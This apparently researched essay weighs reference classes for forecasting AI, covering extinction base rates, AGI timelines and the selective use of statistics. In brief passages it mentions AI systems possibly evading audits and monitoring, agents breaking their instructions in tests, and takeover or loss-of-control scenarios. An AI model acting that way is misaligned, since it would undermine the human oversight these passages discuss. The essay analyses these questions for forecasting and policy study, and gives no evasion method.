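Their main agreement is that AI is a normal technology until strong AGI (artificial general intelligence) exists, and that nothing about strong AGI will be normal if someone builds and deploys it within ten years. They define strong AGI as systems that can learn, adapt, work independently and coordinate at least as well as the best people, and do virtually everything people do faster and more cheaply. Before such systems exist, both groups expect people to move to other tasks as AI takes over some, and research to speed up without exploding.

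The *AI 2027* team and Narayanan and Kapoor also agreed that AI progress would be uneven before strong AGI, which they thought would probably not arrive before 2029. AI might match experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, yet still fail unpredictably at booking a flight in 2029. The *AI 2027* team gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for strong AGI, while Narayanan and Kapoor expected people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years. Both groups wanted independent audits and protection for whistleblowers, and neither would let current AI run critical systems on its own. They thought rapid AI progress in secret would be dangerous whether or not it led to an intelligence explosion.

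So the two groups disagree about when, and by what route, AI will stop being normal. Narayanan and Kapoor think that strong AGI cannot come out of a laboratory, because a system would have to learn from long use in the world. *Lab vs. Life*, Second Thoughts' critique of their essay, points out that on this view each advance in AI has to wait until people have widely deployed the one before, so the main question is how long each wave takes. If a wave takes ten years, the normal view will hold for a long time. If the only deployment that matters is inside an AI company, a wave might take weeks.

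### The evidence since then

Figures on the wider economy mostly look normal. According to a survey in Narayanan's slides, 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5 to 3.5% of all working hours. If AI makes each of those hours about a quarter more productive, that use would have raised labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. The journalist Derek Thompson wrote in May 2026 that economic growth was average, unemployment was under 5%, and employment and wages were rising for radiologists, whose jobs had seemed vulnerable. On 19 November 2026 the technology scholar Lee Vinsel called the adoption of generative AI so normal as to be boring.

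Little of this counts against *AI 2027*, which also expects gradual change until AI can do research by itself. On this view, hours of use are also a poor measure of importance, since a government official could settle a tariff policy in one session with a chatbot.

| What people might observe | Narayanan and Kapoor | *AI 2027* authors |
|---|---|---|
| AI matches experts on most existing benchmarks by 2028 | Possible | Possible |
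| Ordinary growth and employment before strong AGI | Expected | Expected |
| AI speeds up AI research somewhat | Expected | Expected |
| Research keeps accelerating as AI takes over its last human tasks | Not expected | Expected |
| Strong AGI within ten years | Not expected | More likely than not |

The useful evidence therefore comes from inside the AI companies, where outsiders see least. By May 2026, Anthropic said its model Claude was writing 80% of the code the company merged. In October, *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore et al., 2026) reported that no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its successors, and that it was unclear how much AI was speeding up research and development.

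*Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) summarises a study that Anthropic commissioned from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Anthropic's benchmark scores had improved in one year by as much as they would previously have improved in two. METR estimated on 5 November that AI help was responsible for 80% of the acceleration, with substantial uncertainty. Anthropic redacted the evidence that METR had found most useful. Salvaggio also notes that Anthropic had a reason to welcome the finding because it was about to sell shares to the public.

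Even taken at face value, the estimate fits both accounts. If research is moving at twice the pace and 80% of the increase is due to AI, then AI has made research about 1.8 times as fast. By the formula above, AI could do that by instantly completing 44% of the work while people did the rest at their usual pace. A tenfold speed-up would require 90%, and a hundredfold speed-up would require 99%. Narayanan and Kapoor's account would become hard to defend if the speed-up kept climbing towards those levels.

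The futurist Ramez Naam, who expects very rapid progress but no sudden explosion, calculated in September 2026 that the feedback loop, in which each AI improvement leads to another, would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. In a simplified version, each improvement leads to another only a fifth as large, so an initial gain of 10% brings 2%, then 0.4%, and the total levels off at 12.5%. If each improvement brought another of the same size, the total would grow without limit. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam also warns that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be doing the same.

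The *AI 2027* team reads the METR study differently. According to Way Into AI's *What mattered · week 47* (2026), the study was the main reason they now think a superhuman AI researcher is most likely to arrive in 2027. Their forecasts for when AI will beat top human experts, which had drifted later during 2025, have moved earlier, to between September 2027 and September 2028. These dates are hard to reconcile with both groups' expectation a year earlier that the world in early 2029 would look much as it did in 2025. The two sides therefore now have a disagreement that the next few years will settle.

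Narayanan and Kapoor have kept their position on jobs and research. *At a glance* lists their June 2026 essay on why AI has not replaced software engineers and won't, and an August essay arguing that AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research. They have narrowed their claim elsewhere. In May 2026 they explained in *AI as Normal Technology* that their argument from slow diffusion covers effects on work but not misuse, because a criminal doesn't need to reorganise a company before causing harm. Against misuse, they rely on society's ability to strengthen its defences. They also accepted that there is mounting evidence that agents can work alone, or nearly so, for very long periods on certain tasks.

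### Does AI meet the membership rule?

AI meets the usual definition of a general-purpose technology, or soon will, and neither optimists nor pessimists dispute this. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 critique, objects that Narayanan and Kapoor move too quickly from saying that AI's effects will arrive gradually to saying that AI is continuous with past technologies. The objection is fair, because plagues and religions can also spread gradually, and they need different regulation from railways.

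The comparison with AI depends heavily on why past technologies took effect slowly. Electrification took forty years because people had to work out the new factory layout, raise the money and put up the buildings, and motors did not make the planning any faster. In *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) separate inventions like the light bulb, whose effect on growth fades once everybody has one, from two kinds with longer-lasting effects: general-purpose technologies like the dynamo, and tools like the microscope that improve research. They regard AI's effect on innovation as a crucial open question. Microscopes still needed scientists to use them, but AI that could do the scientist's work would remove some of the old delays, such as working out what to build. It would leave others, such as getting permission to build it.

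The expectation that institutions will keep control has a similar weakness. Governments learned to regulate electricity by regulating the people who owned power stations. Narayanan and Kapoor think that audits, monitoring and limits on what a system may access will work on AI too. They may be right, but the evidence has to come from tests on AI, because power stations and other earlier technologies could not try to evade such controls. The Prospect essay *Artificial intelligence isn't magic. It's just weird* (2025) adds that AI is much harder to understand than electricity. The EA Forum post *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* objects that Narayanan himself foresees systems to which chief executives could hand over most of their big decisions. He would answer that someone still chooses to hand them over and remains accountable.

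An optimist could redefine the class to include only technologies that do nothing important without human direction. Every past case would qualify, and so would most current AI. Whether future AI qualifies depends on whether it can do research and act on its own, which is what optimists and pessimists disagree about. A forecaster has to settle that question before grouping AI with electricity, so the slow spread of electricity can't show that strong AGI is far away.

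## Ways of choosing a comparison without assuming the answer

Comparing AI with electricity, gorillas or old scares already assumes something about AI. Writers on forecasting have suggested several ways to keep that assumption from determining the forecast, from averaging many reference classes to declining to give a number. All of them still require a judgement about AI at some point, and it helps to know where that judgement enters.

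### Averaging many classes

A forecaster who can't choose between classes could use all of them. Freitas-Groff tried this in 2023 and knew of no earlier attempt for advanced AI. Besides the displaced species, known extinction threats, organisations and past inventions, he included two classes that he found much less informative. One was the record of existing AI systems, for which he fitted statistical curves to deaths in a database of AI incidents and extended them to eight billion deaths, but he warned that none of the curves fitted properly. The other was defective products in the United States, where makers recall 58.5% of car models within fifty years.

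Within each class he started with equal weights, reduced them for estimates that largely repeated one another, and sometimes adjusted them where his intuition was strong. Across classes, he gave the most weight to displaced species, then to known extinction threats, and far less to the rest. He put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2070 between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6, with an average of about 0.03% to 4%. He estimated that AI would control 5% to 60% of humanity's current resources. He doesn't show how he got the ends of these ranges, but readers can check most of the averages.

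The low and high averages for extinction come from two ways of averaging the same estimates.

| Period after the arrival of superhuman AI | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | How many times larger the arithmetic mean is |
|---|---|---|---|
| First ten years | 1.04% | 0.0071% | 146 |
| First fifty years | 3.75% | 0.032% | 116 |
| Whole lifetime | 4.98% | 0.13% | 38 |

The geometric mean multiplies the estimates and takes a root, so tiny estimates affect it far more than they affect the arithmetic mean. The two classes he weights most heavily have fifty-year arithmetic means of 0.0054% and 6.69%. With equal weights, their arithmetic mean would be 3.3% and their geometric mean 0.19%. Among defective products, his smallest figure is a 1 in 5 billion chance of death from meat. Figures like that help bring the geometric mean for the class down to 0.06%, compared with an arithmetic mean of 2.3%.

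The right average depends on why the forecaster has several classes. If one class describes AI correctly but the forecaster doesn't know which, the arithmetic mean is correct, because a 50% chance of facing a 6.69% risk is already a 3.3% risk, however small the other figure is. The geometric mean makes more sense if every class provides a rough estimate of the same risk, and each estimate is as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low. The dispute between optimists and pessimists looks more like the first situation, because each side thinks the other has compared AI to the wrong kind of thing. That favours the arithmetic mean, which is the higher of the two, but the choice still depends on a judgement about AI.

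Some of his summary figures are also wrong. For existing AI systems, he gives a fifty-year geometric mean of 0.139% and a maximum of 0.104%, but an average can't exceed the largest number in it. He gave the ten-year maximum, and the fifty-year one should be 0.52%. The geometric mean for that class is about twice the arithmetic mean, because nine of the twelve estimates are zero and he replaced the zeros with the smallest non-zero estimate only when calculating the geometric mean. These errors hardly matter, since he gives the class little weight. The geometric mean is also higher for the share of resources that organisations eventually control, at 59% against 40%, but this is not a mistake. He calculates the geometric mean from odds instead of probabilities, and one of his measures, the 99.9% of people who are citizens of a state, has odds of 999 to 1, which pull the average up.

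The errors in the figures for AI control are more serious. He reports averages of 15.7% and 25.8% over fifty years, which he rounds to 16–26%. The second is meant to be a geometric mean, but it is too high. The geometric mean for displaced species, the class with the most weight, is only 0.0141%, and even if all four classes counted equally, the combined figure would be about 5%. Putting a third of the weight on species and sharing the rest equally roughly reproduces his ten-year average, and the same weights give about 2.5% over fifty years. So 25.8% is probably 2.58% with the decimal point in the wrong place. The arithmetic mean is too low, because he gives AI's share of the economy an average of 30.5% when the smallest estimate in the list is 52%. Correcting that would raise 15.7% to roughly 22%. His main surprise still holds after these corrections, since AI control of resources is much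 more likely than extinction on either average.

David Manheim, a superforecaster (someone with a top record in forecasting tournaments), also recommends using several classes. In *Multitudinous outside views* (2020), he asks how long the North Korean leader Kim Jong-un will live. Men in North Korea live to 68 on average. Kim's brother died at 46, his father at 70 and his grandfather at 82. A better class might be dictators of small nuclear powers who know that Muammar Gaddafi was killed after giving up his weapons programme, but Kim is its only member. Manheim concludes that every reference class comes from some model of the world, so a forecaster should consult several models. Luke Muehlhauser made a similar case on LessWrong in 2013 and suggested that people say "an outside view" instead of "the outside view".

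Readers of Manheim's post asked how to choose the weights, and one offered $100 to anyone who could solve the problem by the end of the following year. Another pointed out that the set of possible classes has no clear boundary. The classes that come to mind depend on a forecaster's experience, so even a careful average covers only the comparisons that somebody happened to think of. Statisticians can test different mixtures on questions with many past outcomes and keep the one that predicts best, but nobody can do that for extinction.

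### Explaining the past cases

Manheim answered that weights are better than nothing, but understanding what causes the outcome is better still. For example, someone who knows that share prices move roughly at random will look up how much the prices of similar shares have varied, and won't care much which similar shares they use.

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, had taken this idea further in *The Outside View isn't magic* (2017). He argued that reference class tennis ends once people have a model that explains the past cases. His example is Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. If a minister rewards schools for higher test scores, the schools find ways to raise scores without teaching children more. People who know why such schemes tend to fail can predict the exceptions, instead of arguing for ever about whether a new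 scheme belongs with the failures. For example, a central bank can aim for a higher national income because a shoe factory's sales are a tiny part of the total, so its manager gains nothing by falsifying them. People can therefore judge a new scheme by asking whether those who control the measure have a reason to manipulate it.

A similar model for AI would have to explain why humans wiped out so many large animals while companies have not wiped out people. One possible explanation is that the outcome depends on whether the more capable party needs the less capable one's cooperation. If so, people could investigate how long AI systems will need human help instead of arguing about which reference class to use. But with so few cases, several other explanations fit just as well. The outcome might depend on whether the less capable party can make laws, or whether the two compete for the same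 land. Choosing between these explanations requires a judgement about how AI works.

When a pattern has no good model, Armstrong asks whether someone is likely to find an explanation for it. He thought someone probably would for Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip, because the trend had lasted for decades and concerned one kind of technology. He was much less impressed by Hanson's growth modes. They rest on very few data points, which somebody selected, and historians can already explain each transition by causes specific to its time. He asked whether a new collection of documents about the Industrial Revolution would change anyone's mind about the origins of agriculture.

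A reader replied that a large enough collection might well change his mind. The reader thought three of the transitions might share a cause in the way innovations spread, as Hanson's book hints. Neither persuaded the other, but their disagreement shifted from whether the cases look alike to whether one cause links them, a question that historical evidence can help answer.

The one kind of outside view Armstrong still trusts is about human error. People underestimate how long projects take, and that bias can explain delays in very different kinds of project. His reasoning implies that forecasters' past error rates are safer to apply to AI than the history of other technologies, and that those error rates are evidence about the forecasters.

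### Fixing the rule in advance

Forecasters can limit cheating by writing down the rule for which cases belong in the reference class before they look at the outcomes, then testing that rule on questions with known answers. The closest worked example in AI is about when AGI will arrive, not whether it will cause a catastrophe.

The method begins with Laplace's rule, (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2). According to *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011), Laplace illustrated it by taking the Earth to be 5,000 years old, counting 1,826,213 sunrises, and putting the chance that the sun would not rise the next day at 1 in 1,826,215. Critics found this absurd, but they ignored his explanation that someone who understood why the sun rises would be far more confident that it would rise again.

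Applied to AGI, the rule gives a strange result. It assumes a 50% chance that researchers would succeed in their first year of trying. In 2021 Tom Davidson, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, replaced the 50% with a starting chance based on how often scientists had achieved other ambitious goals. He called the result a semi-informative prior, because it uses a little information about the technology and ignores the evidence about recent progress. If the starting chance is 1/*m*, then after *n* failed years the chance of success in the next year is

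1 / (*m* + *n*).

Laplace's rule is the case where *m* is 2. If the 64 years from 1957 to 2020 count as failures, the formula gives these chances for the following sixteen years.

| Starting chance per year | Chance of AGI from 2021 to 2036 |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (Laplace's rule) | 20% |
| 1 in 100 | 9% |
| 1 in 300 | 4% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.5% |

Davidson thought a starting chance between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 was reasonable, with a central estimate of about 1 in 300. The range depends on which goals he treats as comparable, so his method still requires choosing a reference class. Two people who disagree about those goals will differ by a factor of about six, a much narrower gap than most in this debate.

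The choice of what to count as a trial also matters. Someone who counts calendar years and starts from 1 in 300 would not reach an even chance of AGI until the 2380s. Davidson also tried counting amounts of research and of computing power. When computing power grows quickly, one year contains many trials. After weighing these approaches, he put the chance of AGI at about 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100. Forecasts that rely mainly on trends in computing power now give much earlier dates, with central estimates in the 2030s, according to Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the RAND Corporation. Those dates depend on the inside view that computing power drives progress in AI, which may well be right.

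The RAND review finds AI forecasting in general still immature. It has too few forecasts that have come due, so nobody can tell how reliable its methods are, and few independent checks of its most influential models. The review recommends testing those models as severely as people test climate models, and using forecasts to prepare for a range of futures without relying on any single date. (Language models wrote most of the review's first draft, and the human researchers checked and revised it.)

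A fair test of Davidson's method would apply it to old goals, such as powered flight or a cure for tuberculosis, using only what people knew at the time. The goals would need to come from documents of the period, because people tend to forget the ones that researchers abandoned. Such a test could show whether the method predicts arrival dates well, but not whether it predicts human extinction well, because there are no past human extinctions to test it on.

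### Correcting rival models with data

The reference class problem is easier to manage for people who make thousands of predictions. In their hospital example, Roth and Tolbert split the patients on whom two models disagree into two groups, by which model gives the higher number. At least one group must contain half or more of these patients.

If the models' average predictions for that group are 10% and 40%, at least one model must be wrong by 15 percentage points or more, whatever the true figure is. Each correction lowers a model's average squared error. Because that error can't fall below zero, the corrections must eventually stop, and when they do the models agree closely on nearly all patients.

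Roth and Tolbert calculate that about 34,000 cases and 800 rounds of correction would bring two fairly good models' predictions within 5 percentage points of each other for 95% of patients. The calculation leaves out constant factors, so it shows only the rough scale. The amount of data needed doesn't grow with the number of facts the hospital records about each patient, so the hospital doesn't have to decide in advance which facts make patients similar.

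None of this works for a single event. Suppose one person puts the risk from the first superhuman AI at 1% and another puts it at 50%. They disagree about only one case. If humanity comes through safely, that outcome favours the first person by only about 2 to 1, because it had a 99% chance on the first view and a 50% chance on the second.

Forecasters could use the method on things that happen often, such as how frequently AI agents break their instructions in tests. If two people's models of AI predicted different results, at least one of them would have to change their model. But they would still have to judge how much they could infer from today's agents about a far more capable system. Every new patient in the hospital comes from the same population as the old ones, whereas superhuman AI might not resemble the systems that people have tested.

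### Declining to give a number

Narayanan and Kapoor, who compare AI with electricity, think that nobody should base policy on a probability of human extinction from AI. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they accept such forecasts as an academic exercise, but argue that a government must justify restricting what people may do. They think a forecaster can justify a probability only with a record of similar cases, a theory from which the number follows, or personal judgement.

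Narayanan and Kapoor place forecasts along a spectrum according to how closely past cases resemble the new one. Previous coin tosses are an excellent guide to the next toss. Estimates of a driver's accident risk might vary by 20% depending on the data, which is good enough for an insurer. Choosing a reference class is harder for Greece leaving the euro, for which the psychologist Philip Tetlock suggested failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements and forced changes of currency. Extinction by AI resembles past cases much less. Narayanan and Kapoor reject animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and mass-casualty accidents as reference classes, because a forecaster can't learn from them whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. They call the difference between AI extinction and other events "a matter of degree, not kind", so someone still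 has to judge how much dissimilarity is too much.

Theory can sometimes help estimate the probability of an event that has never been observed. Nobody has seen an asteroid cause a global catastrophe, but astronomers have recorded thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to large ones. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests worldwide. AI has no equivalent theory, because the uncertainty is about technical progress and government rather than a physical system.

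The remaining option is personal judgement, which people usually trust because of a good record. The essay argues that such a record is weak evidence here. Suppose two forecasters both know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, while the other never goes below 1%, even for an event with a one-in-a-million chance. They differ on only one event in a hundred, and their scores on those events are almost the same. Showing with 95% confidence that the first is better would take about a hundred million forecasts with one common scoring rule, and about a trillion with another. Someone could therefore have an outstanding record on elections and still be wrong by a factor of a thousand about the probability of extinction.

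Freitas-Groff had answered a broader version of this objection the year before. He thought that some classes remain more plausible than others even when there are many, and that the spread of their estimates shows what range is reasonable. This is a weak reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, because people disagree about which classes are plausible, and the spread depends on which classes someone included. He also argued that the exercise reveals which classes a person has to rely on to reach a high or a low number. That point holds despite their objection and his own arithmetical errors. In his collection, only the megafauna that humans wiped out give an extinction figure well above 50%, so anyone who cites a base rate that high should have to defend that comparison.

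Another reply is that governments have to act whether or not they have a number. Suppose a safety rule would cost £1 billion and would prevent a £1 trillion disaster if one were coming. The rule is worth the money if the chance of disaster is above 0.1%, so a government that rejects it because of its cost has in effect judged that the chance is lower. A reader of the essay made a similar point, asking how Narayanan and Kapoor can be confident that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk if forecasts are so unreliable. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. The reader thought the policies should also do more good than harm if the risk is high.

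A second reader gave them some support, arguing that AI forecasts lack the obvious baseline that asteroid forecasts have. An asteroid forecast can start from what would happen if nobody tried to deflect the asteroid, but companies work on making AI systems controllable anyway, as part of making a good product. Two forecasters who give 5% and 20% may be assuming different amounts of safety work, and they would need to agree on that amount before the gap between their numbers could show a disagreement about the risk.

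Narayanan and Kapoor openly treat high and low estimates differently. They list reasons why forecasters might exaggerate the risk, such as the influence of a field whose members believe that AI will change the world. They leave out reasons why forecasters might underestimate it, because people are using the high estimates to argue for restrictions, and they think the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to restrict others. That is a reasonable principle for a government to use in deciding who has to justify a policy, but it gives no reason to think the risk is small.

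## Do both camps use base rates only when they help?

People in each camp suspect the other of choosing base rates to suit a conclusion they had already reached. Selective appeal means accepting a base rate when it supports one's view and rejecting a comparable one when it does not, without a reason that applies to both. For example, someone selling a flat might quote the average price on their own street, which is high, and then bid for a flat across town based on the city average, which is low. That is selective appeal if they switch averages only because it benefits them. But if nobody has sold a flat on the second street for years, they have to use the city average whether or not it favours them.

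The charge appears in the comments below *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*, Yudkowsky's 2010 complaint about people who use the outside view to end an argument. One participant wrote that people carry out "a selective search for a reference class that supports a foregone conclusion" and then call the result an outside view. The participant thought the conclusion came from an inside view at best and wishful thinking at worst. In either case, calling it an outside view hides the reasoning that others would need to check.

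Some apparent double standards have innocent explanations, such as different beliefs about what AI is. Someone who thinks of AI as a tool will compare it with electricity, and someone who thinks of it as an agent will compare it with species and conquerors. Both are comparing AI with things they believe are of the same kind.

People may also change base rates because they are answering different questions. A doctor uses one group of patients to estimate how long recovery takes and a different group to estimate the chance of dying. Similarly, a forecaster can use past inventions to estimate how fast AI will spread without thinking they show whether it is dangerous.

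A speaker may also use an opponent's method without believing in it. When taw classed belief in a singularity with prophecies that had all failed, Yudkowsky answered that beliefs in a future just like the past had all failed too. He was showing that taw's method would discredit both views. A reader who took this as Yudkowsky's own forecast might wrongly accuse him of inconsistency for rejecting such reference classes elsewhere.

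### How people choose between statistics

Psychologists have tested whether people judge a statistic by the conclusion it supports. Van Boven, Ramos and colleagues (2019), in *It depends*, asked 307 Israeli students about a plan to expel Eritrean and Sudanese asylum seekers from south Tel Aviv in order to reduce crime. All the students saw the same figures. Of 385 residents who had committed a crime, 208 were asylum seekers, or 54%. Of the 20,000 asylum seekers in the area, 200 had committed a crime, or 1%. (The 208 and the 200 ought to be the same number.)

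The researchers asked a third of the students which figure mattered most to their own view of the plan. The share of criminals who were asylum seekers was the choice of 56% of those who supported expulsion, compared with 19% of opponents. The share of asylum seekers who were criminals was the choice of 49% of opponents, compared with 10% of supporters. Asylum seekers made up 52% of residents and 54% of criminals, so they were committing crimes at about the same rate as their neighbours, though the 54% sounds damning by itself.

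A second study asked 576 American adults about two bans, one more popular with Republicans and the other with Democrats.

| Proposed ban | Figure | Supporters who chose it | Opponents who chose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel from several mostly Muslim countries | 72% of immigrant terrorists came from a Muslim country | 62% | 8% |
| Travel from several mostly Muslim countries | 0.00004% of immigrants from Muslim countries were terrorists | 6% | 56% |
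| Assault weapons | 4 of 6 mass shooters owned one | 56% | 14% |
| Assault weapons | 4 of 12 million owners committed a mass shooting | 9% | 53% |

Van Boven and colleagues think the tiny figures are more informative. That is debatable, since the two kinds of figure measure different things and both matter. A supporter of the travel ban could answer that the 72% indicates what share of attacks by immigrants a ban might prevent, while the tiny figure indicates how many harmless people it would shut out for each attacker.

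Comparing each person's two answers gives better evidence of bias. Of the 576 participants, 359 supported one ban and opposed the other. Among these, 62% chose the large figure for one ban and either the tiny figure or the overall rate of the rare event for the other. Someone who mainly wanted to know how many attacks a ban might prevent should have chosen the same kind of figure for both. When asked what an unbiased expert would choose, only 35% of the same people switched in this way, which suggests that many participants could see past their own side when prompted.

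The researchers did not assign people their political opinions, so these studies cannot prove that the opinions caused the choices. Perhaps people instead come to support bans because they find large percentages persuasive. Van Boven and colleagues doubt this, because such people should then have supported both bans. In four further studies, participants chose a statistic to put in a letter to a politician, and their choices were much the same as when they said what mattered to them personally. People seem to weigh evidence in private much as they would if they were trying to persuade somebody.

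People may also exaggerate how one-sided their opponents are. When opponents of the travel ban had to predict which figure a supporter would choose, 83% said the large one, but only 62% of supporters chose it.

Van Boven and colleagues found in their American study that the partisan gap was wider among people who were good with numbers. This fitted an influential theory that clever people are better at defending what they already believe, but later research has challenged it. In *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large US probability sample*, Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) tested the main experiment behind the theory on 2,355 Americans. Each participant read a table comparing cities that had and had not adopted a policy, such as gun control, and said whether the policy had made things better or worse. The researchers decided at random which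 answer was correct. People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly when the answer suited their politics. Those who were good with numbers did better overall, but the gap was the same for them as for everyone else.

So numerical skill neither widened the bias nor removed it. This experiment tested how people read a table, whereas Van Boven and colleagues tested which of several figures people thought important, so it does not undermine their main finding. The bias does not appear on every divisive subject. In *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning*, Maguire and colleagues (2022) gave 1,114 people similar problems about masks, vaccines and lockdowns, and found that Democrats and Republicans did equally well whichever answer was correct.

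An experiment by Dawson, Gilovich and Regan (2002), which Van Boven and colleagues describe, may help explain why each AI camp criticises the other's reference classes so effectively. Participants had to test a rule, such as one saying that people with a certain emotional trait die young. They were better at finding evidence that could refute the rule when it threatened them. The explanation is that people ask whether they *can* believe a welcome claim, but whether they *must* believe an unwelcome one. Someone with an interest in the answer can therefore still raise a sound objection. The optimist is right that Neanderthals did not design *Homo sapiens*, and the pessimist is right that reactors do not plan. The problem arises when neither examines their own reference classes as closely.

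People also condemn others for reasoning that they use themselves. In *People Make the Same Bayesian Judgment They Criticize in Others*, participants criticised the morals and intelligence of someone who had judged two people differently because of the groups they belonged to. They shared less money with that person and paid to punish them. But the participants made the same judgement when they had to make one themselves. They objected because they thought people should be treated equally. That concern hardly arises when AI is compared with reactors or gorillas, so the experiment is only loosely relevant to AI. It does suggest that people who attack someone else's base rate may still use one themselves.

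### How far this applies to AI

Arguments about AI show much the same confusion between the two kinds of figure as the experiments did. Andreessen can truthfully say that AI pessimists share a belief with millenarian cults, since those cults all expect a catastrophe. But a listener needs to know how many of the people who expect a catastrophe are cultists, and those people also include scientists who warn of pandemics. Pessimists can make the same mistake. Every species that lost control of its fate to humans was less capable than humans, but the useful figure is how often a less capable species loses control when it meets a more capable one. Grace pointed out that this doesn't always happen, since elephants don't rule gnats.

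Participants in the experiments had both figures in front of them, but nobody has either figure for AI. They were also students and online workers who answered within minutes, whereas the leading commentators on AI have argued in public for years. Arguing in public could make commentators more careful, because other people can quote their old essays back at them, or more committed to their positions. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect it makes them more committed. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they write that claiming a high probability of doom seems to have become a way to signal identity and loyalty to the cause. They may be right, but claiming a low probability can signal loyalty to a different group.

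No published study appears to have measured selective appeal to base rates among people who write about AI, though one would be fairly easy to design. Researchers could show commentators a reference class with its outcomes hidden and ask how relevant it is to AI. They could then show half of them a reassuring record and half an alarming one, and ask again. If the ratings changed with the record, the commentators would be judging the class by its outcomes. Without such a study, psychological research gives a reason to expect selective appeal in both camps, but it cannot show that any particular person appeals to base rates selectively.

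### The symmetry check

We can apply a symmetry check to one speaker at a time by seeing whether they also accept a reference class on a question where it counts against their view.

In the 2010 thread, a commenter questioned whether Hanson used the outside view consistently. Hanson had criticised people who want to broadcast messages into space and assume that any aliens able to harm us will be peaceful. He said the obvious outside view of contact with aliens was the record of previous contacts. The commenter asked why it was not the trend of contacts becoming more peaceful as technology advances, which would predict very peaceful aliens. The commenter said Hanson had argued in more or less this way that AIs would trade with people, and asked why he extended the trend for AIs but not for aliens.

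This is a good check because it keeps the evidence the same and changes only the question. Hanson has a possible answer, since he expects AI systems to develop inside the human economy, while aliens would share no laws, markets or history with us. That difference would matter whether the line pointed towards peace or war, so it is a legitimate reason to treat the two cases differently.

Hanson also did well on another check in the same thread. Someone had observed that most stars seem intact, which could equally suggest that aliens within radio range are harmless. He granted that this was also an outside statistic and weak evidence that aliens don't consume stars, even though it counted against his position.

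A symmetry check tests consistency, so someone can pass it with a bad reference class or fail it with a true conclusion. Whoever runs the check also chooses the awkward question, so they can cheat as easily as the person they are checking. The question should fit the speaker's own rule for what belongs in the reference class, or at least the rule implied by the reasons they give.

The table sets out what critics could say about five well-known positions.

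| Speaker | Uses | Rejects or leaves out | Reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andreessen | Past panics about technology | Warnings that proved right | A panic is irrational, and a legitimate concern is something else |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | The spread of electricity and similar technologies | All classes offered for the probability of AI extinction | The past can offer insight but not that probability |
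| Hanson | Sudden jumps in economic growth | What happened to the societies left behind | AI would be part of the human economy |
| Yudkowsky | The evolution of humans | Hanson's growth jumps; failed prophecies | Evolution shows a cause at work |
| *AI 2027* authors | Trends in AI capability | Steady economic growth; failed predictions of doom | AI that can do research would change the causes of growth |

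### Three positions on the optimists' side

Andreessen's use of past panics is the easiest to fault. His definition of a panic leaves out warnings that proved right, so he never has to explain why Henderson's warning about leaded petrol should count for less than the panic over electric light. He also doesn't apply the record of past panics to his own fears. In the same essay where he dismisses AI extinction as a panic, he argues that the greatest risk from AI is that China will come to dominate it. This is also a warning that a new technology could bring disaster, so if the failure of past warnings is a reason to discount the warning about extinction, it is a reason to discount his too.

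In his defence, the warning about China concerns what a government would do with AI, which is a more familiar kind of danger than a machine that decides to kill everyone. He also has an argument against extinction that doesn't rely on history. He thinks the idea is a category error, because AI is code that people own and control, not a living thing that evolution has shaped to fight for survival. Pessimists have answers to that argument, but it is the right kind of argument for them to answer, and it makes his list of panics unnecessary. The charge of selective appeal holds for his use of the list but doesn't apply to his argument about what AI is.

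Narayanan and Kapoor seem at first to contradict themselves. In 2024 they rejected every reference class for AI extinction, but a year later, in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they relied on lessons from past technological revolutions to predict slow change and continued human control.

They had prepared part of their defence in the 2024 essay, which allowed that past breakthroughs and catastrophes can provide qualitative insights. They objected to a government restricting people because of a probability calculated from such cases. The 2025 essay calculates no such probability, and much of it concerns how quickly technologies spread, which has plenty of past cases. On the speed of change, the accusation confuses how fast technologies spread with how likely a catastrophe is.

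The charge of using base rates selectively is harder to dismiss on the question of control. If history can't be used to judge the risk of losing control of superintelligent AI, it can't be used for reassurance either. Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that they consider superintelligence, as usually described, an incoherent idea, and that they expect control to last because of particular methods such as monitoring and audits. Those are arguments about AI systems, and the history of electricity adds little to them. They attach no probabilities to their forecast, but calling it the median outcome implies that the chance of faster change is at most about 50%.

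They draw a qualitative lesson from factories but would not let a pessimist draw one from gorillas. Their reason, as the AI Futures Project quotes them, is that intelligence is too poorly defined to compare across species on a single scale, and that what matters is power, meaning the ability to change one's environment. In their view, technology has given people that power, so we should study how technology changes what people can do.

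The AI Futures Project answers with a spoof paper from 2017 that uses the same reasoning to argue that no machine could ever be larger than a human. Size isn't a single scale either, since a snake can be forty feet long and six inches wide, but a jumbo jet is still plainly bigger than a person. The spoof is a fair reply to the claim that intelligence can't be compared at all, but a weaker one to the claim about power, which Grace also makes. The two groups disagree here about what AI is, and neither is using history only when it helps.

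Hanson expects an upheaval based on his growth modes, but he does not expect an AI takeover. These views are consistent, because how fast a change happens and who controls it are separate questions. But the societies that changed first in past transitions often displaced or conquered the others, so the record is also relevant to control. A forecaster who uses it to predict the speed of the next transition needs to explain why displacement or conquest would not happen again too.

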